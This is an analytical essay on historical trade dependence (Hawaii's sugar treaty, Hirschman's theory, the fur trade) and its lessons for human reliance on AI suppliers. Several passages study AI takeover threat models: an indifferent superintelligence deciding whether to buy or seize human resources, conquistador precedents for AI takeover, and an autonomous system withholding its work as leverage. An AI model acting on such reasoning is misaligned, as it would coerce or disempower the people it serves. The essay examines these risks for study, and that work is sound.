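# Historical dependence on technologically superior trading partners and what it suggests about human reliance on AI

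## Trade dependence, bargaining power and the comparison with AI

Trade dependence exists when ending a trade would hurt one side much more than the other. It has arisen many times between societies with unequal technology. From the sixteenth century onward, peoples in the Americas, Africa, Asia and the Pacific obtained metal tools, cloth, firearms, credit and military protection from outsiders who could supply them better or more cheaply. Some grew richer and stayed independent. Others saw their terms worsen over time, and a number came under foreign rule. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to use this history as a guide to what may happen to people who rely on AI systems, or on the companies and governments that control those systems.

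Dependence differs from ordinary interdependence, where a break would hurt both sides badly. Europe, for instance, buys advanced AI chips and models from American companies, but the equipment for printing such chips comes from a single Dutch firm, ASML, as the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) notes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. Dependence also differs from conquest, where one side takes what it wants by force. A dependent society agrees to each deal, usually with good reason, because by that point refusing would leave it worse off.

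### How a deal divides the gain

Bargaining power is the ability to get a larger share of the joint gain from a deal. It depends heavily on a side's fallback, or outside option, which is what that side can get if no deal is made. Under a simple rule, each side gets its fallback plus half of what remains of the joint gain after subtracting both fallbacks.

Suppose two societies can produce a joint gain of 100 by trading. Without the deal, the weaker side could get 40 and the stronger side 20. If they split the remaining 40 equally, the weaker side ends with 40 + 20 = 60 and the stronger with 20 + 20 = 40. Now suppose the weaker side's fallback drops to 10, perhaps because its people have stopped making something they used to make for themselves. There is now 70 to split, so the weaker side gets 10 + 35 = 45, even though the trade still produces 100. With a joint gain *G* and fallbacks *w*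 and *s*, the weaker side gets (*G* + *w* − *s*)/2, so each one-unit drop in its fallback reduces its income by half a unit.

| Situation | Joint gain | Weaker side's fallback | Stronger side's fallback | Weaker side gets | Stronger side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Weaker side's fallback falls | 100 | 10 | 20 | 45 | 55 |
| Stronger side's fallback rises | 100 | 40 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
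| Weaker side's fallback falls, trade grows | 130 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 70 |
| Both fallbacks move against the weaker side | 100 | 0 | 30 | 35 | 65 |

A side can lose 15 because its partner has found someone else to deal with, even if it keeps all its own skills and alternatives. Growth can also hide the change. If the trade becomes 30 percent more productive while the weaker side's fallback collapses, its income stays at 60, and people there may not notice anything until the growth stops.

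Once both fallbacks have moved against it, the weaker side gets 35, less than the 40 it could have had on its own before the trade began. It still accepts, because its only alternative is now zero. In this way, a series of voluntary deals can leave a society poorer than if it had never traded. The weaker side is also now more dependent than its partner. If trade broke down, it would lose all its income, while the stronger side would lose 35 out of 65. At the start, the partner was more dependent. It would have lost half its income, while the society with the worse technology would have lost a third.

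The equal split is an assumption, and a more patient or better-informed side may get more than half. A more serious limit is that the rule applies only to bargaining, so it doesn't cover cases where one side can simply take the goods.

### Three relationships

The comparison with AI can mean three different things, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for the others.

The relationship between AI suppliers and the users and countries that buy from them is the closest to ordinary trade. An AI supplier is a company or state that controls access to AI models or to the chips that run them. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. To ensure compliance, the company shut both off for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access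 After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later.

Europeans took the episode as proof that Washington holds a "kill switch". Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks they overreacted. He argues that officials were responding in haste to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) with the only tool they had, export controls, and that a government trying to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than stopping its most profitable companies from selling. This is a fair point about how likely another cutoff is, but it does less to settle the terms of access. Reiners also reports that the European Union's most senior digital official went to Washington mainly to get a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, and did not get one.

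Europe's options in a cutoff therefore matter even if no cutoff comes. Reiners points to Chinese open-weight models, whose makers publish the files so that others can run the models without permission. He thinks they perform comparably to American models and are much cheaper to run. If he is right, they improve Europe's fallback even if Europe never switches to them.

For a single firm, the danger is often hold-up, in which one side demands better terms after the other has made investments that are only worthwhile within the relationship. Carvalho's example is a company that has cut its workforce and rebuilt its operations around AI. If the leading suppliers then raise prices together, the company can either pay the higher prices or use inferior models and fall behind its competitors.

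Citizens facing governments and employers that use AI are in a different position, because they may not be buying anything. They provide labour, taxes and sometimes military service, and they won part of what they receive in return because employers and states could not manage without them. Here AI would mainly improve the stronger side's fallback, as in the row of the table where it rises from 20 to 50. Carvalho focuses mostly on this kind of conflict between humans, including the possibility that elites who no longer need workers would lose their reasons to support democratic institutions.

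The remaining relationship is between humanity and AI systems that act for themselves, where it is least obvious that any bargaining would happen. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) works out when it would. He imagines an AI far more capable than any human, which gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. The AI gains most from theft without punishment, less from buying, and least from theft followed by punishment. It therefore buys if humans would really punish theft, which they would do only if punishing it harmed them less than tolerating it.

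Thompson then takes humanity's protections away one at a time:

- If humans cannot punish the AI but can move to a rival one, the AI limits what it takes for fear of driving them off.
- If there is no rival, an AI that expects to go on taking for a long time leaves people enough to keep producing.
- If it has no long-term stake in them, people can still threaten to produce only what they need to survive. An AI patient enough to wait for future output then has to pay for it in advance.

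Human welfare falls at each step. The worst result requires that humans have no credible sanctions and no exit, and that the AI is short-sighted. This conclusion is more hopeful than that of most writing on the subject, but all three protections in the list depend on the AI having a use for something that humans produce. An AI that could get the same output without people would have none of these reasons to hold back.

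People could also lose control over AI less dramatically, by becoming too dependent on it to switch it off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI infrastructure to a power grid, which a society cannot switch off without immense harm, and predicts that switching off AI will become more harmful as reliance deepens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about organisations. Managers may keep the legal authority to stop a system, and physical access to it, yet be unable to use either because they have no workable alternative. The remedies the paper lists all help maintain a fallback: independent backup systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for changing over.

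### Who has compared AI with colonial history

Carvalho gives the most developed version in a January 2025 discussion paper. He asks how human-level AI might leave most people destitute or worse, and he calls the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the "closest precedent". He presents this outcome as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to plan for, and allows that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

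He looks to colonialism because he finds earlier automation a poor guide to AI. Industrial machines took over particular physical tasks, and displaced workers could move into jobs that needed more thought. AI takes over the thinking, in many kinds of work at once. A few companies can sell it worldwide, and governments treat it as a matter of national security. He describes three routes to disaster: economic power concentrating in the AI sector, the breakdown of democratic institutions, and a collapse in human skill. The colonial comparison mostly concerns the last of these. In a footnote, he gives the milder example of the samurai in nineteenth-century Japan, highly skilled swordsmen who were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles.

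Carvalho's historical evidence is about coercion. Colonial governments confiscated land and children and targeted religious rituals, hunting and fishing, and native political institutions. Communities lost the people from whom the young would have learned, and many could neither keep up the old way of life nor enter the new one. Very little of this was trade, so the comparison is strong as a description of where a society can end up but much weaker as evidence that buying useful things from a more advanced partner leads there. Carvalho's argument about economic concentration also depends on powerful AI not becoming cheap to build and run anywhere, because suppliers would then lose most of their ability to threaten anyone with denial of service. He thought cheap AI more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in the same month as his paper.

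Others have used the history more loosely. Lobo, in *The Silicon Conquistadors*, quotes a 2024 book by Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt that likens the arrival of AI to that of the conquistadors, and he reads the historian Yuval Noah Harari as warning of a "digital colonialism" in which algorithms rule everyone. Similar language now appears in European politics to describe dependence on AI suppliers. Sergey Lagodinsky, a vice-chair of the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, wrote in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026) that Europe is becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires". Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks tying European industry to the leading American AI companies. These are political slogans more than historical arguments, but they show which relationship currently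 worries European politicians.

People could also lose influence more gradually than in a conquest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even incremental improvements in AI can weaken human influence over the economy, culture and nation-states. As AI replaces human labour and thinking in these areas, voting and consumer choice lose some of their force. Losing influence and becoming poorer are separate outcomes. In the worked example, a side whose share falls from 60 to 45 still has more than the 40 it could have had alone.

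### How much people rely on AI now

In August 2026, 60.8 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI, and 40.5 percent of those with jobs used it for work, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Use at work has not risen steadily. It was 45.2 percent in May on the same tracker, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*. Frequent use has grown faster, with the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rising from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*.

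Dependence is what people would lose if access stopped, and none of these figures measures it. The tracker's estimates of working time come closer. Generative AI took up 5.3 percent of all US work hours in August and saved about 2.1 percent. If these estimates are right, American workers would have needed about one extra hour in fifty to make up for a sudden cutoff that month. A society that cannot feed or defend itself without its supplier is far more dependent than that. The average may hide firms that have already reorganised around AI, and a survey of individual workers will miss systems that run without anyone prompting them. Still, most of the dependence these writers fear lies in the future, and most people who use AI at work could for now go back to doing without it.

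### Disease, conquest and the choice of cases

Trade was rarely the only thing that weakened a society's bargaining position. Epidemics killed a large part of the population of the Americas, and a society that has lost many of its workers, soldiers and leaders has a worse fallback regardless of what it trades. Armies deliberately weakened societies in the same way. When a people lost its independence after decades of trade, it is often hard to tell how much the trade contributed.

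*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from three Iberian conquests that a small force with only moderately better technology and strategy can defeat far larger powers, and that an AI might do likewise. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Readers objected that disease explained much of their success, since smallpox swept through Mexico before the final assault on the Aztec capital and Pizarro arrived amid a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. The third case answers the objection better. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers, against enemies who had gunpowder and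 were suffering from neither plague nor civil war.

That answers the point about disease, but Afonso's case is still one of conquest, since he took the ports by force. Local allies also complicate the comparison, because between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors fought beside Cortés at the end. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies. Kokotajlo infers that an AI takeover might look more like one group of humans, with AI advisers, defeating another than like humans fighting robots. Citizens could then lose out to other people first, and everyone could lose out to the AI afterwards.

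Kokotajlo also answers the charge that he picked convenient cases. He argues that three spectacular conquests by people from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have a long list of failures to set against them. This reply may hold for conquest, but it does not transfer to trade, because trade that ended badly is better remembered than uneventful trade. Historians write about kingdoms that lost their independence, while a village that bought iron pots for two centuries without harm may have left no written record. Estimating how often dependence led to subjection would require counting those villages too. The known cases can show that a mechanism existed, how it worked and sometimes how large its effect was, but they cannot give a probability that reliance on AI will end the same way.

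### When a mechanism carries over

A historical mechanism carries over if it would also operate in human reliance on AI. Three questions help to decide whether it does.

1. *What did it change in the bargain?* It may have lowered the weaker side's fallback, raised the stronger side's, or replaced bargaining with force. Higher prices alone are poor evidence of any of these, because prices also move with costs and harvests.

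2. *Did it need hostile intent?* A common objection to the colonial comparison is that colonisers wanted land, while AI has no such hunger. The objection is a good one against mechanisms that worked only because somebody meant to subjugate the other side. It has no force against those that worked through many people each making a sensible purchase, or through a partner who was merely indifferent, like the AI in Thompson's model.

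3. *Does AI change the same thing?* The answer can differ between the three relationships, and even between products. A supplier can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers overnight. It cannot recall an open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded, although the customer still needs chips to run it.

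## Unequal need and the threat to stop trading

When one country needs a trade more than its partner does, the partner's government can threaten to stop trading and demand something in return for continuing. This is the simplest way for dependence to become power, and it works between countries that are at peace and owe each other nothing. Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, set out the theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945).

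### Hirschman's theory

Hirschman distinguished two ways in which trade strengthens a country. The supply effect is that imports give it more of the goods it needs, including goods for war. The influence effect is that it gains power over its trading partner, because the partner would be worse off if the trade stopped. To keep the trade going, the partner's government should be willing to give up anything worth less than that loss. It might offer a naval base, a vote, or a promise not to deal with a third country.

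The trade can be voluntary and fair. It creates influence only if the partner gains from it, and the more the partner gains, the more it would lose if the trade stopped. A government that wants influence therefore has a reason to offer generous terms. Hirschman also expected exporters who depended on such trade to speak up for the foreign buyer in their own country's politics.

Both sides can threaten to stop trading, so their bargaining power depends on the difference between their losses. In Hirschman's illustration, if a small country's exports to a large one stop, the small country has to find new buyers for 80 percent of its exports, while the large one has to replace 3 percent of its imports.

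Hirschman's main evidence was German trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. In 1938 Germany bought 59 percent of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52 percent of its imports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of German trade in either direction. He argued that the Nazi government deliberately dominated the trade of several small countries so that they could not refuse its demands.

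Later research has weakened this evidence. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, used archival records of Germany's foreign exchange balances for 1938–40 and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. Part of the region's dependence on Germany came from the earlier collapse of its trade with the Soviet Union, and the adjusted figures resemble the pattern of 1913. The shares were unequal, but Nazi strategy may have contributed less to them than Hirschman thought, and Germany may have gained less from them.

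### From threat to bargain

To test whether unequal need matters more generally, the economists Liu and Yang (2024), in *International Power*, built a model of the threat and measured its strength for pairs of countries around the world. They revised both in the 2025 version of *International Power*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Events in the model happen in this order:

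1. *Investment.* Before anyone knows whether there will be a quarrel, firms place orders abroad. In the 2024 draft they also pay in advance for the equipment they need to produce the goods or to use them.
2. *Dispute.* Two governments may then fall out, possibly over something unrelated to trade. Either can pay a fixed cost to open negotiations.
3. *Threat.* One government threatens to withhold its exports in whichever sector would hurt the other most. The target cannot rearrange its other orders in time, but it can threaten to withhold exports of its own.
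4. *Bargain.* The governments settle before either carries out its threat. They split the gain from avoiding a break equally, so the side with more to lose pays half the difference between the two losses.

Nobody actually stops any trade in this model, so a historian who counted only embargoes would find no sign of power at all.

The target's loss is roughly *s*/*θ*, where *s* is the share of its spending on traded goods that goes to the threatened product from that partner. The trade elasticity, *θ*, measures how readily buyers switch to another country's version. Suppose a country spends 10 percent of its traded-goods budget on a partner's machinery, and the elasticity is 2. Losing the machinery costs it about 5 percent of that budget. If the partner would lose 1 percent from retaliation, the target pays half the difference, or 2 percent. With an elasticity of 5, the target's loss falls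 to 2 percent and its payment to 0.5 percent.

Investment makes the target's position worse, which is a form of hold-up between countries. In the 2024 draft, the loss is *s* multiplied by (1/*θ* + *m*), where *m* is the part of the product's final cost that the importer has already sunk into equipment for using it. If *m* is 0.4, the loss in the first example rises from 5 percent to 9 percent, and the payment doubles to 4 percent. In the 2025 version, which moves investment to an appendix, the target is stuck mainly because it cannot change its orders in time.

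Liu and Yang derive their measure of power from the formula. For each sector, they divide the share of one country's imports that comes from its partner by the sector's elasticity. They then add up the results and subtract the same sum for the partner. A small country can score highly if it sells something that others cannot easily replace, as Taiwan does with semiconductors. In 2010, during a dispute over fishing rights, China halted exports to Japan of critical minerals used in hybrid cars and guided missiles. Japan got about 87 percent of its imports of these minerals from China, which controlled 97 percent of world production.

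An individual firm buys from the cheapest supplier and has no reason to consider that its purchase adds slightly to the whole country's dependence. In the model, private buyers therefore import too much from potential adversaries, and a government can improve matters with a tariff on those imports.

To test this, Liu and Yang combined trade data for 2001 to 2021 with 19 million events between governments that software had extracted from news reports. When power between two countries became more unequal by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), their diplomatic engagement rose by 38.4 percent the following year. Engagement might have caused the trade, so they also predicted each country's dependence from its imports before 2000 and the later growth in its suppliers' sales to the rest of the world. The effect remained and was larger for goods that are hard to replace. Its size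 is much less certain than its direction, because the 2024 draft, which didn't weight sectors by elasticity, put the increase at 9.6 percent.

They also found that governments try to reduce their exposure. When a close election brought a new party to power in one country and soured its relations with a trading partner, the partner adjusted its trade to gain power over that country, mostly by buying less from it. A one-standard-deviation worsening of relations raised the typical country's power from the middle of the range to the 85th percentile.

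More engagement doesn't mean more concessions, however. Liu and Yang acknowledge that they cannot assess what the negotiations achieved, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Iacoviello, in *Discussion of “International Power” by Ernest Liu and David Yang*, points out that their measure for the United States and Saudi Arabia jumps for both an arms deal and the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. He also asks which of their results shows that trading according to comparative advantage is a bad idea, and none does. The results are good evidence that governments notice unequal dependence and act on it, but evidence that the weaker side gives way has to come from individual cases.

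### Ending up worse off than without trade

A country that makes concessions to keep a trade may still gain from it overall. In *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade* (working paper 1994, journal article 1997), McLaren asks when the concessions would outweigh the gains from the trade.

Marjorie Bowker, a retired judge, campaigned in 1988 against Canada's free trade agreement with the United States. Supporters pointed out that Canada could cancel the agreement on six months' notice. Bowker replied that the United States could too. Once Canadian firms had rebuilt factories and retrained workers for the American market, Washington could demand concessions on other matters by threatening to pull out.

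McLaren turned this into a model with one small country, one large country and two goods. Workers first choose which good to make, and they cannot change later. Then the governments settle the terms of trade. If workers in the small country expect a friendly negotiation, they move into the export industry, because it will pay best. Once they have moved, their country can no longer make enough of the other good for itself, so its government badly needs a deal. No worker has made a mistake, but each move slightly weakens the government's bargaining position. Everyone in the country shares that cost, so nobody takes it into account when choosing.

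If the two economies are fairly similar, or the two goods are poor substitutes for each other, the small country ends up worse off than if it had never traded. It would do better if everyone expected a trade war, because its workers would then keep making both goods. In the extreme case, the large country takes all of the small country's wealth. A society could therefore reach the last row of the previous section's table through sensible private decisions alone.

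McLaren's remedies are for the small country either to support the industry that competes with imports or to commit never to negotiate. A later reply, *A note on bilateral trade agreements in the presence of irreversible investment*, finds a less drastic remedy, which is to specialise only partly. A small country that does so can still end up better off than it would be without trade.

The result depends on there being one partner and one round of bargaining. A large country that wants foreigners to keep investing in trade with it has a reason to keep its word, and a small country with several customers is harder to pressure. The result also depends on the investment being specific to the partner. McLaren thinks the most serious weakness of Hirschman's book is that it never acknowledges the importance of sunk costs. If Bulgarian farmers could have sold their tobacco elsewhere at little cost,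 Germany's 59 percent share would have mattered much less.

### Sugar and the Hawaiian Kingdom

Hawaii is the best-documented case of this mechanism because a single treaty created the dependence and came up for renewal at a known date. In the 1870s Hawaii was an independent kingdom that grew some sugar. American tariffs of 20 to 42 percent between 1850 and 1870 had limited how much it could profitably sell to the United States, its natural market, according to La Croix's *Economic History of Hawaii*. Sugar interests helped elect King Kalakaua in 1874, and he immediately sought a trade agreement.

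The United States and Hawaii signed the agreement in 1875, and it took effect the next year. It let Hawaiian sugar into the United States and most American manufactured goods into Hawaii free of duty. The kingdom also promised not to give other countries similar privileges or lease them its ports, according to the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *December 6, 1885*. After seven years, either side could end the agreement with a year's notice. The United States had largely strategic motives, including a fear that Britain would acquire the islands. HistoryNet quotes the US envoy in Honolulu as saying that generous trade would "hold those islands with hooks of steel". This is what Hirschman called the influence effect seventy years later.

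The terms were very generous to Hawaiian planters. Econlib's *Hawaii*, a chapter by the economist Frank Taussig, explains that the American price of sugar did not fall because most imports still paid duty. The planters sold at that price duty-free, which amounted to a gift of two cents a pound from the US Treasury. Their exports to the United States grew from 21 million pounds in 1876 to 114 million in 1883 and 224.5 million in 1890. The number of plantation workers rose from 3,921 in 1872 to 20,536 in 1892, mostly through immigration from China, Japan and Portugal.

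The rest of the economy became less important. In the 1850s the islands had supplied wheat and potatoes to the Pacific coast, but they later imported most of their food. The planters, mostly Americans or people of American descent, acquired most of the best land and much of the political influence.

*The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade* (La Croix and Grandy, 1997) argues that the treaty's normal operation gradually worsened Hawaii's bargaining position. By the time the first term ended in 1883, the planters had spent heavily on land and irrigation that would be profitable only if they could sell to the United States. The United States had little comparable at stake, and it was losing tariff revenue, about $2.5 million in 1882 by La Croix and Grandy's estimate (reported in Somerville's *A Sweet Deal*). Some American exporters valued the treaty, and an 1880s pamphlet, *Reciprocity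 Treaty with Hawaii*, defended it as a very profitable trade for California. But Hawaii was a negligible market for the United States as a whole.

The US Senate made renewal conditional on the exclusive right to use Pearl Harbor and build a coaling and repair station there. The king refused. Most Native Hawaiians also opposed further concessions, but the planters, who stood to lose their fortunes, wanted the treaty renewed. In July 1887 the king's opponents forced him to accept a new cabinet and a constitution that removed much of his authority. A pro-American government won the election in September, and in October the king signed the renewal, which included the rights to Pearl Harbor.

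The outside power had barely needed to press its demand, because people inside the country pressed it instead. A threat to a small country's trade mainly affects those who profit from the trade, and by 1887 they were powerful enough to change the constitution. Hirschman's figures for shares of exports and imports would not show this, because they don't distinguish between interests within a country.

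Three years later the planters lost the advantage they had bargained for. The McKinley Tariff of 1890 let raw sugar from every country enter the United States duty-free and paid American growers two cents a pound in compensation. Hawaii still had duty-free access, but now so did Cuba and Java. The price of sugar in the islands reportedly fell from $100 to $60 a ton in a single day, and total merchandise exports dropped from $13 million in 1890 to $10 million in 1891 and $8 million in 1892. The islands' sugar output did not shrink, even though the price had fallen below the cost of production by the summer of 1892. This is what one would expect of planters who had already put their money into plantations, since selling at a loss on the original investment was better than not selling at all.

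La Croix and Grandy describe the tariff as opportunism towards Hawaii. Castle (1999), in *U.S. Commercial Policy and Hawai'i, 1890—1894*, makes a strong case that it was nothing of the kind. William McKinley wanted cheap sugar for voters in the western states, and Secretary of State James Blaine wanted a way to open Latin American markets. Hawaii hardly came up in the debate. The damage was accidental, though Blaine soon tried to use it. In 1891 he offered Hawaiian growers the same payment as American ones, in return for:

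- permanent and exclusive naval rights at Pearl Harbor,
- a promise that Hawaii would make no treaty with another power without first informing Washington,
- a right to land American troops to restore order.

Queen Liliuokalani, who had succeeded her brother that year, rejected every term. In January 1893 she proposed a new constitution that would have restored some of the monarchy's powers. A group of American residents overthrew her, with help from the US minister and troops from an American warship. The government they formed immediately asked the United States to annex Hawaii. President Grover Cleveland opposed annexation, and Congress did not approve it until 1898, during the war with Spain.

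Until 1890, many planters opposed annexation because it would end the contracts that bound their Asian workers to them, as it eventually did. They changed their minds because a treaty could lapse and Congress could change a tariff, but sugar grown inside the United States would always count as American. Companies sometimes deal with hold-up in the same way, by merging with the partner they depend on. The planters protected their investments by merging the whole country with the United States, so people who had not made those investments lost their state too. More than 21,000 Native Hawaiians, over half of those counted in the census, signed a petition against annexation.

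Sugar was only one of the causes. Disease had reduced the native population from about 71,000 in 1853 to 41,000 in 1890, American interest in Pearl Harbor predated the treaty, and the queen might have kept her throne if the warship had not come. Taussig, who writes about the Hawaiian monarchs with open contempt, still concedes that the planters had other motives and disagreed among themselves about annexation. La Croix and Grandy claim only that the treaty's effects contributed significantly to the overthrow, and the sequence of events supports that claim well.

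Dependence did not make Hawaii poor. Plantation wages rose from 60 percent of the American level in 1866 to 85 percent in 1890, according to figures in Somerville's essay. Hawaii lost its self-government during a long boom, after a short slump.

### Who pays attention

Hirschman later thought he had made the weaker side look too helpless. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), he criticised his younger self for ignoring forces that unequal trade itself sets in motion. A small country may want its freedom more than a large one wants to dominate it. It can also put its best diplomats on the one or two relationships that matter most to it, while the large country has to divide its attention among many. Comparing how much economic harm each side could inflict is therefore a poor way to predict which will give in.

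Hawaii supports this only in part. Kalakaua travelled to Washington and obtained a treaty far more valuable to his kingdom than to the United States, as a more attentive negotiator might. In 1890, however, Congress ruined the islands' main industry because its attention was on Cuba and Brazil. A distracted partner is less likely to try coercion but more likely to do harm without noticing, and the weaker side's diplomats may find nobody to bargain with.

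The argument about attention depends on the assumption that the stronger side has too few people to follow every relationship closely, a limit AI could remove. A government or company with enough computing power could use AI to track each customer's contracts, usage and alternatives, and to prepare for every negotiation as thoroughly as the customer does. The customer could use AI too, but if it relied on the other side's models, it would be getting advice from its opponent when it most needed independence.

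Hirschman's point about attention looks even weaker when applied to AI systems that act for themselves. Many copies of a system can work at the same time, so it could deal with a million people without neglecting any of them, while a person's time is limited. His point about desire may still hold, because people could care more about governing themselves than an indifferent system cared about ruling them, and the system might then settle for less than it could take. That depends entirely on what the system wants, which the history of trade between human societies doesn't help us predict.

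### Cutting off AI models and chips

Governments already restrict access to AI across borders. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries outside a group of close allies. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, shortly before companies had to comply. In April 2025 US officials began to require a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip the American company Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier limits. They allowed the sales that summer, and Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese regulators then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip, much as Liu and Yang's results would predict for a country whose supplier has turned hostile.

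AI companies can also cut customers off themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based.

The clearest case for AI models is the US suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order on June 12, 2026, in a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred even the company's own foreign employees from using the models. Officials gave no specific details of their security concern, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US bans Anthropic from exporting most advanced AI systems to other countries*. They lifted the controls after the company agreed to additional safeguards.

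Foreign customers thus lost a leading product within a day, through no fault of their own, and had no say in when it came back. But the episode is weak evidence about dependence. Chow (2026) notes in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that Anthropic had released the two models only that Tuesday, so users had had about three days to build anything around them. Hawaii's planters, by contrast, had been investing for seven years when their treaty came up for renewal. A similar order against a model that hospitals, banks and ministries had used for years would be a much better test, but it would also do much more harm. The US government also didn't ask other governments for anything in exchange for restoring access.

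Whether the mechanism carries over depends first on how easily customers can switch suppliers. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports a warning that Chinese developers could gain from the order. In Liu and Yang's terms, the elasticity for models is fairly high at the moment because rival companies offer similar ones, which keeps the threat small. The elasticity is much lower for the most advanced chips, which few firms can make.

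Customers' alternatives are also less secure than they look, because the American and Chinese governments could both restrict exports at the same time. Li (2026) reported in *AI's new gatekeepers* in July that both countries were tightening control of the most capable models, and that governments wanted a say in when companies release them and who may use them.

McLaren's condition that the investment be specific to one partner matters just as much. A firm that has reorganised its work around AI in general has invested heavily, but it can carry most of that investment over to a different supplier. It becomes vulnerable to one supplier when it has trained its staff on that company's tools, adapted a model it cannot move elsewhere, or spent a year getting a single system through security approval. Governments that want to limit hold-up could address these supplier-specific investments before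 they try to build everything at home.

In Liu and Yang's model, competitive exporters lose almost nothing when their government stops a sale, because they earn no profit above their costs. Liu and Yang note that this may not hold where producers set prices well above cost. It does not hold for an AI company, which spends heavily on training a model and relatively little on serving one more customer, so it loses nearly the full price of each lost subscription. Large groups of customers therefore have some power over the company. They have less power over its government, which can order a cutoff without bearing the loss itself.

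Local beneficiaries are the part of the Hawaiian story most likely to recur. A country that relies on foreign AI will have businesses whose products run on foreign models, data-centre operators who host those models, and officials whose departments cannot function without them. If the supplier's government asks for a concession, perhaps on taxation or privacy law, these groups will have good reasons to urge their own government to accept, without being disloyal or mistaken about their own interests. This is only a prediction so far, but it suggests that a country's total spending on foreign AI matters less than whether those who would suffer most from a cutoff can also decide what the country gives up to avoid one.

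Reducing dependence also has risks. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) shows that countries that cut their trade ties may need to make fewer concessions to keep the peace, but they also lose a reason for restraint, which can make disputes more likely to escalate. Two powers that need each other's chips, minerals or models have more to lose from a war than two self-sufficient ones.

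An AI system that acts for itself could threaten to withhold its own work if it were able to refuse and wanted something that people could give it. People could threaten to withhold electricity, chips and repairs for as long as the system depended on them for these. As with Hawaii and the United States, the result would depend on which side could replace the other sooner. People would be in the planters' position if they had spent years building their hospitals and power networks around the system before anyone discussed terms.

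## Rival traders and the loss of a second buyer

McLaren's small country was easy to pressure because it had only one partner. A second partner changes the bargain even if it never trades anything, because its offer becomes the weaker side's new fallback. In the standard example, the joint gain is 100, and the fallbacks are 40 for the weaker side and 20 for the stronger, so the weaker side gets 60. If a rival now offers the weaker side a deal worth 70, only 100 − 70 − 20 = 10 remains to split equally, and the weaker side gets 70 + 5 = 75.

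If the rival leaves, the weaker side's share returns to 60 only if it can still get 40 by itself. While the rival's offer stands, being able to do without both traders doesn't affect the weaker side's income, so its people have little reason to notice that they are losing that ability. If they can get only 10 by themselves when the rival leaves, their share falls from 75 to 45.

| Situation | Weaker side's best fallback | Weaker side gets | Stronger side gets |
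|---|---|---|---|
| One trader | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| A rival offers 70 | 70 | 75 | 25 |
| The rival leaves | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| The rival leaves after local alternatives have decayed | 10 | 45 | 55 |

The danger for people who sell to outsiders is monopsony, a market with a single buyer. The North American fur trade both gained and lost rival buyers, and one company kept accounts detailed enough to measure how much sellers benefited when a rival arrived.

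### Furs at Hudson Bay

The English Crown chartered the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670. The company built posts on the shore of the bay and waited for Native traders to bring furs, mainly beaver, which European hatters made into felt. The economic historians Carlos and Lewis used the company's records to work out what those traders received for their furs.

Post managers counted everything in "made beaver", the value of one prime beaver skin. In 1730 York Factory, the largest post, took in furs officially worth 47,656 made beaver and handed over goods and gifts officially worth 33,734. *Agents of their Own Desires* (Carlos and Lewis, 2001) expresses the second figure as a percentage of the first, which gives a price index of about 71. The index is useful for tracking changes over time. A figure below 100 doesn't mean that the company cheated anyone, since the official prices were mainly a guide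 for bookkeeping.

At Fort Albany, the index stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731. It jumped to 81 in 1732, when the French trader La Vérendrye entered the region, and kept rising. At York Factory, it jumped in 1738, the year La Vérendrye set up a post in the area that supplied its furs, and reached 115 in the early 1750s. By then, the same furs bought over 60 percent more goods than in 1730.

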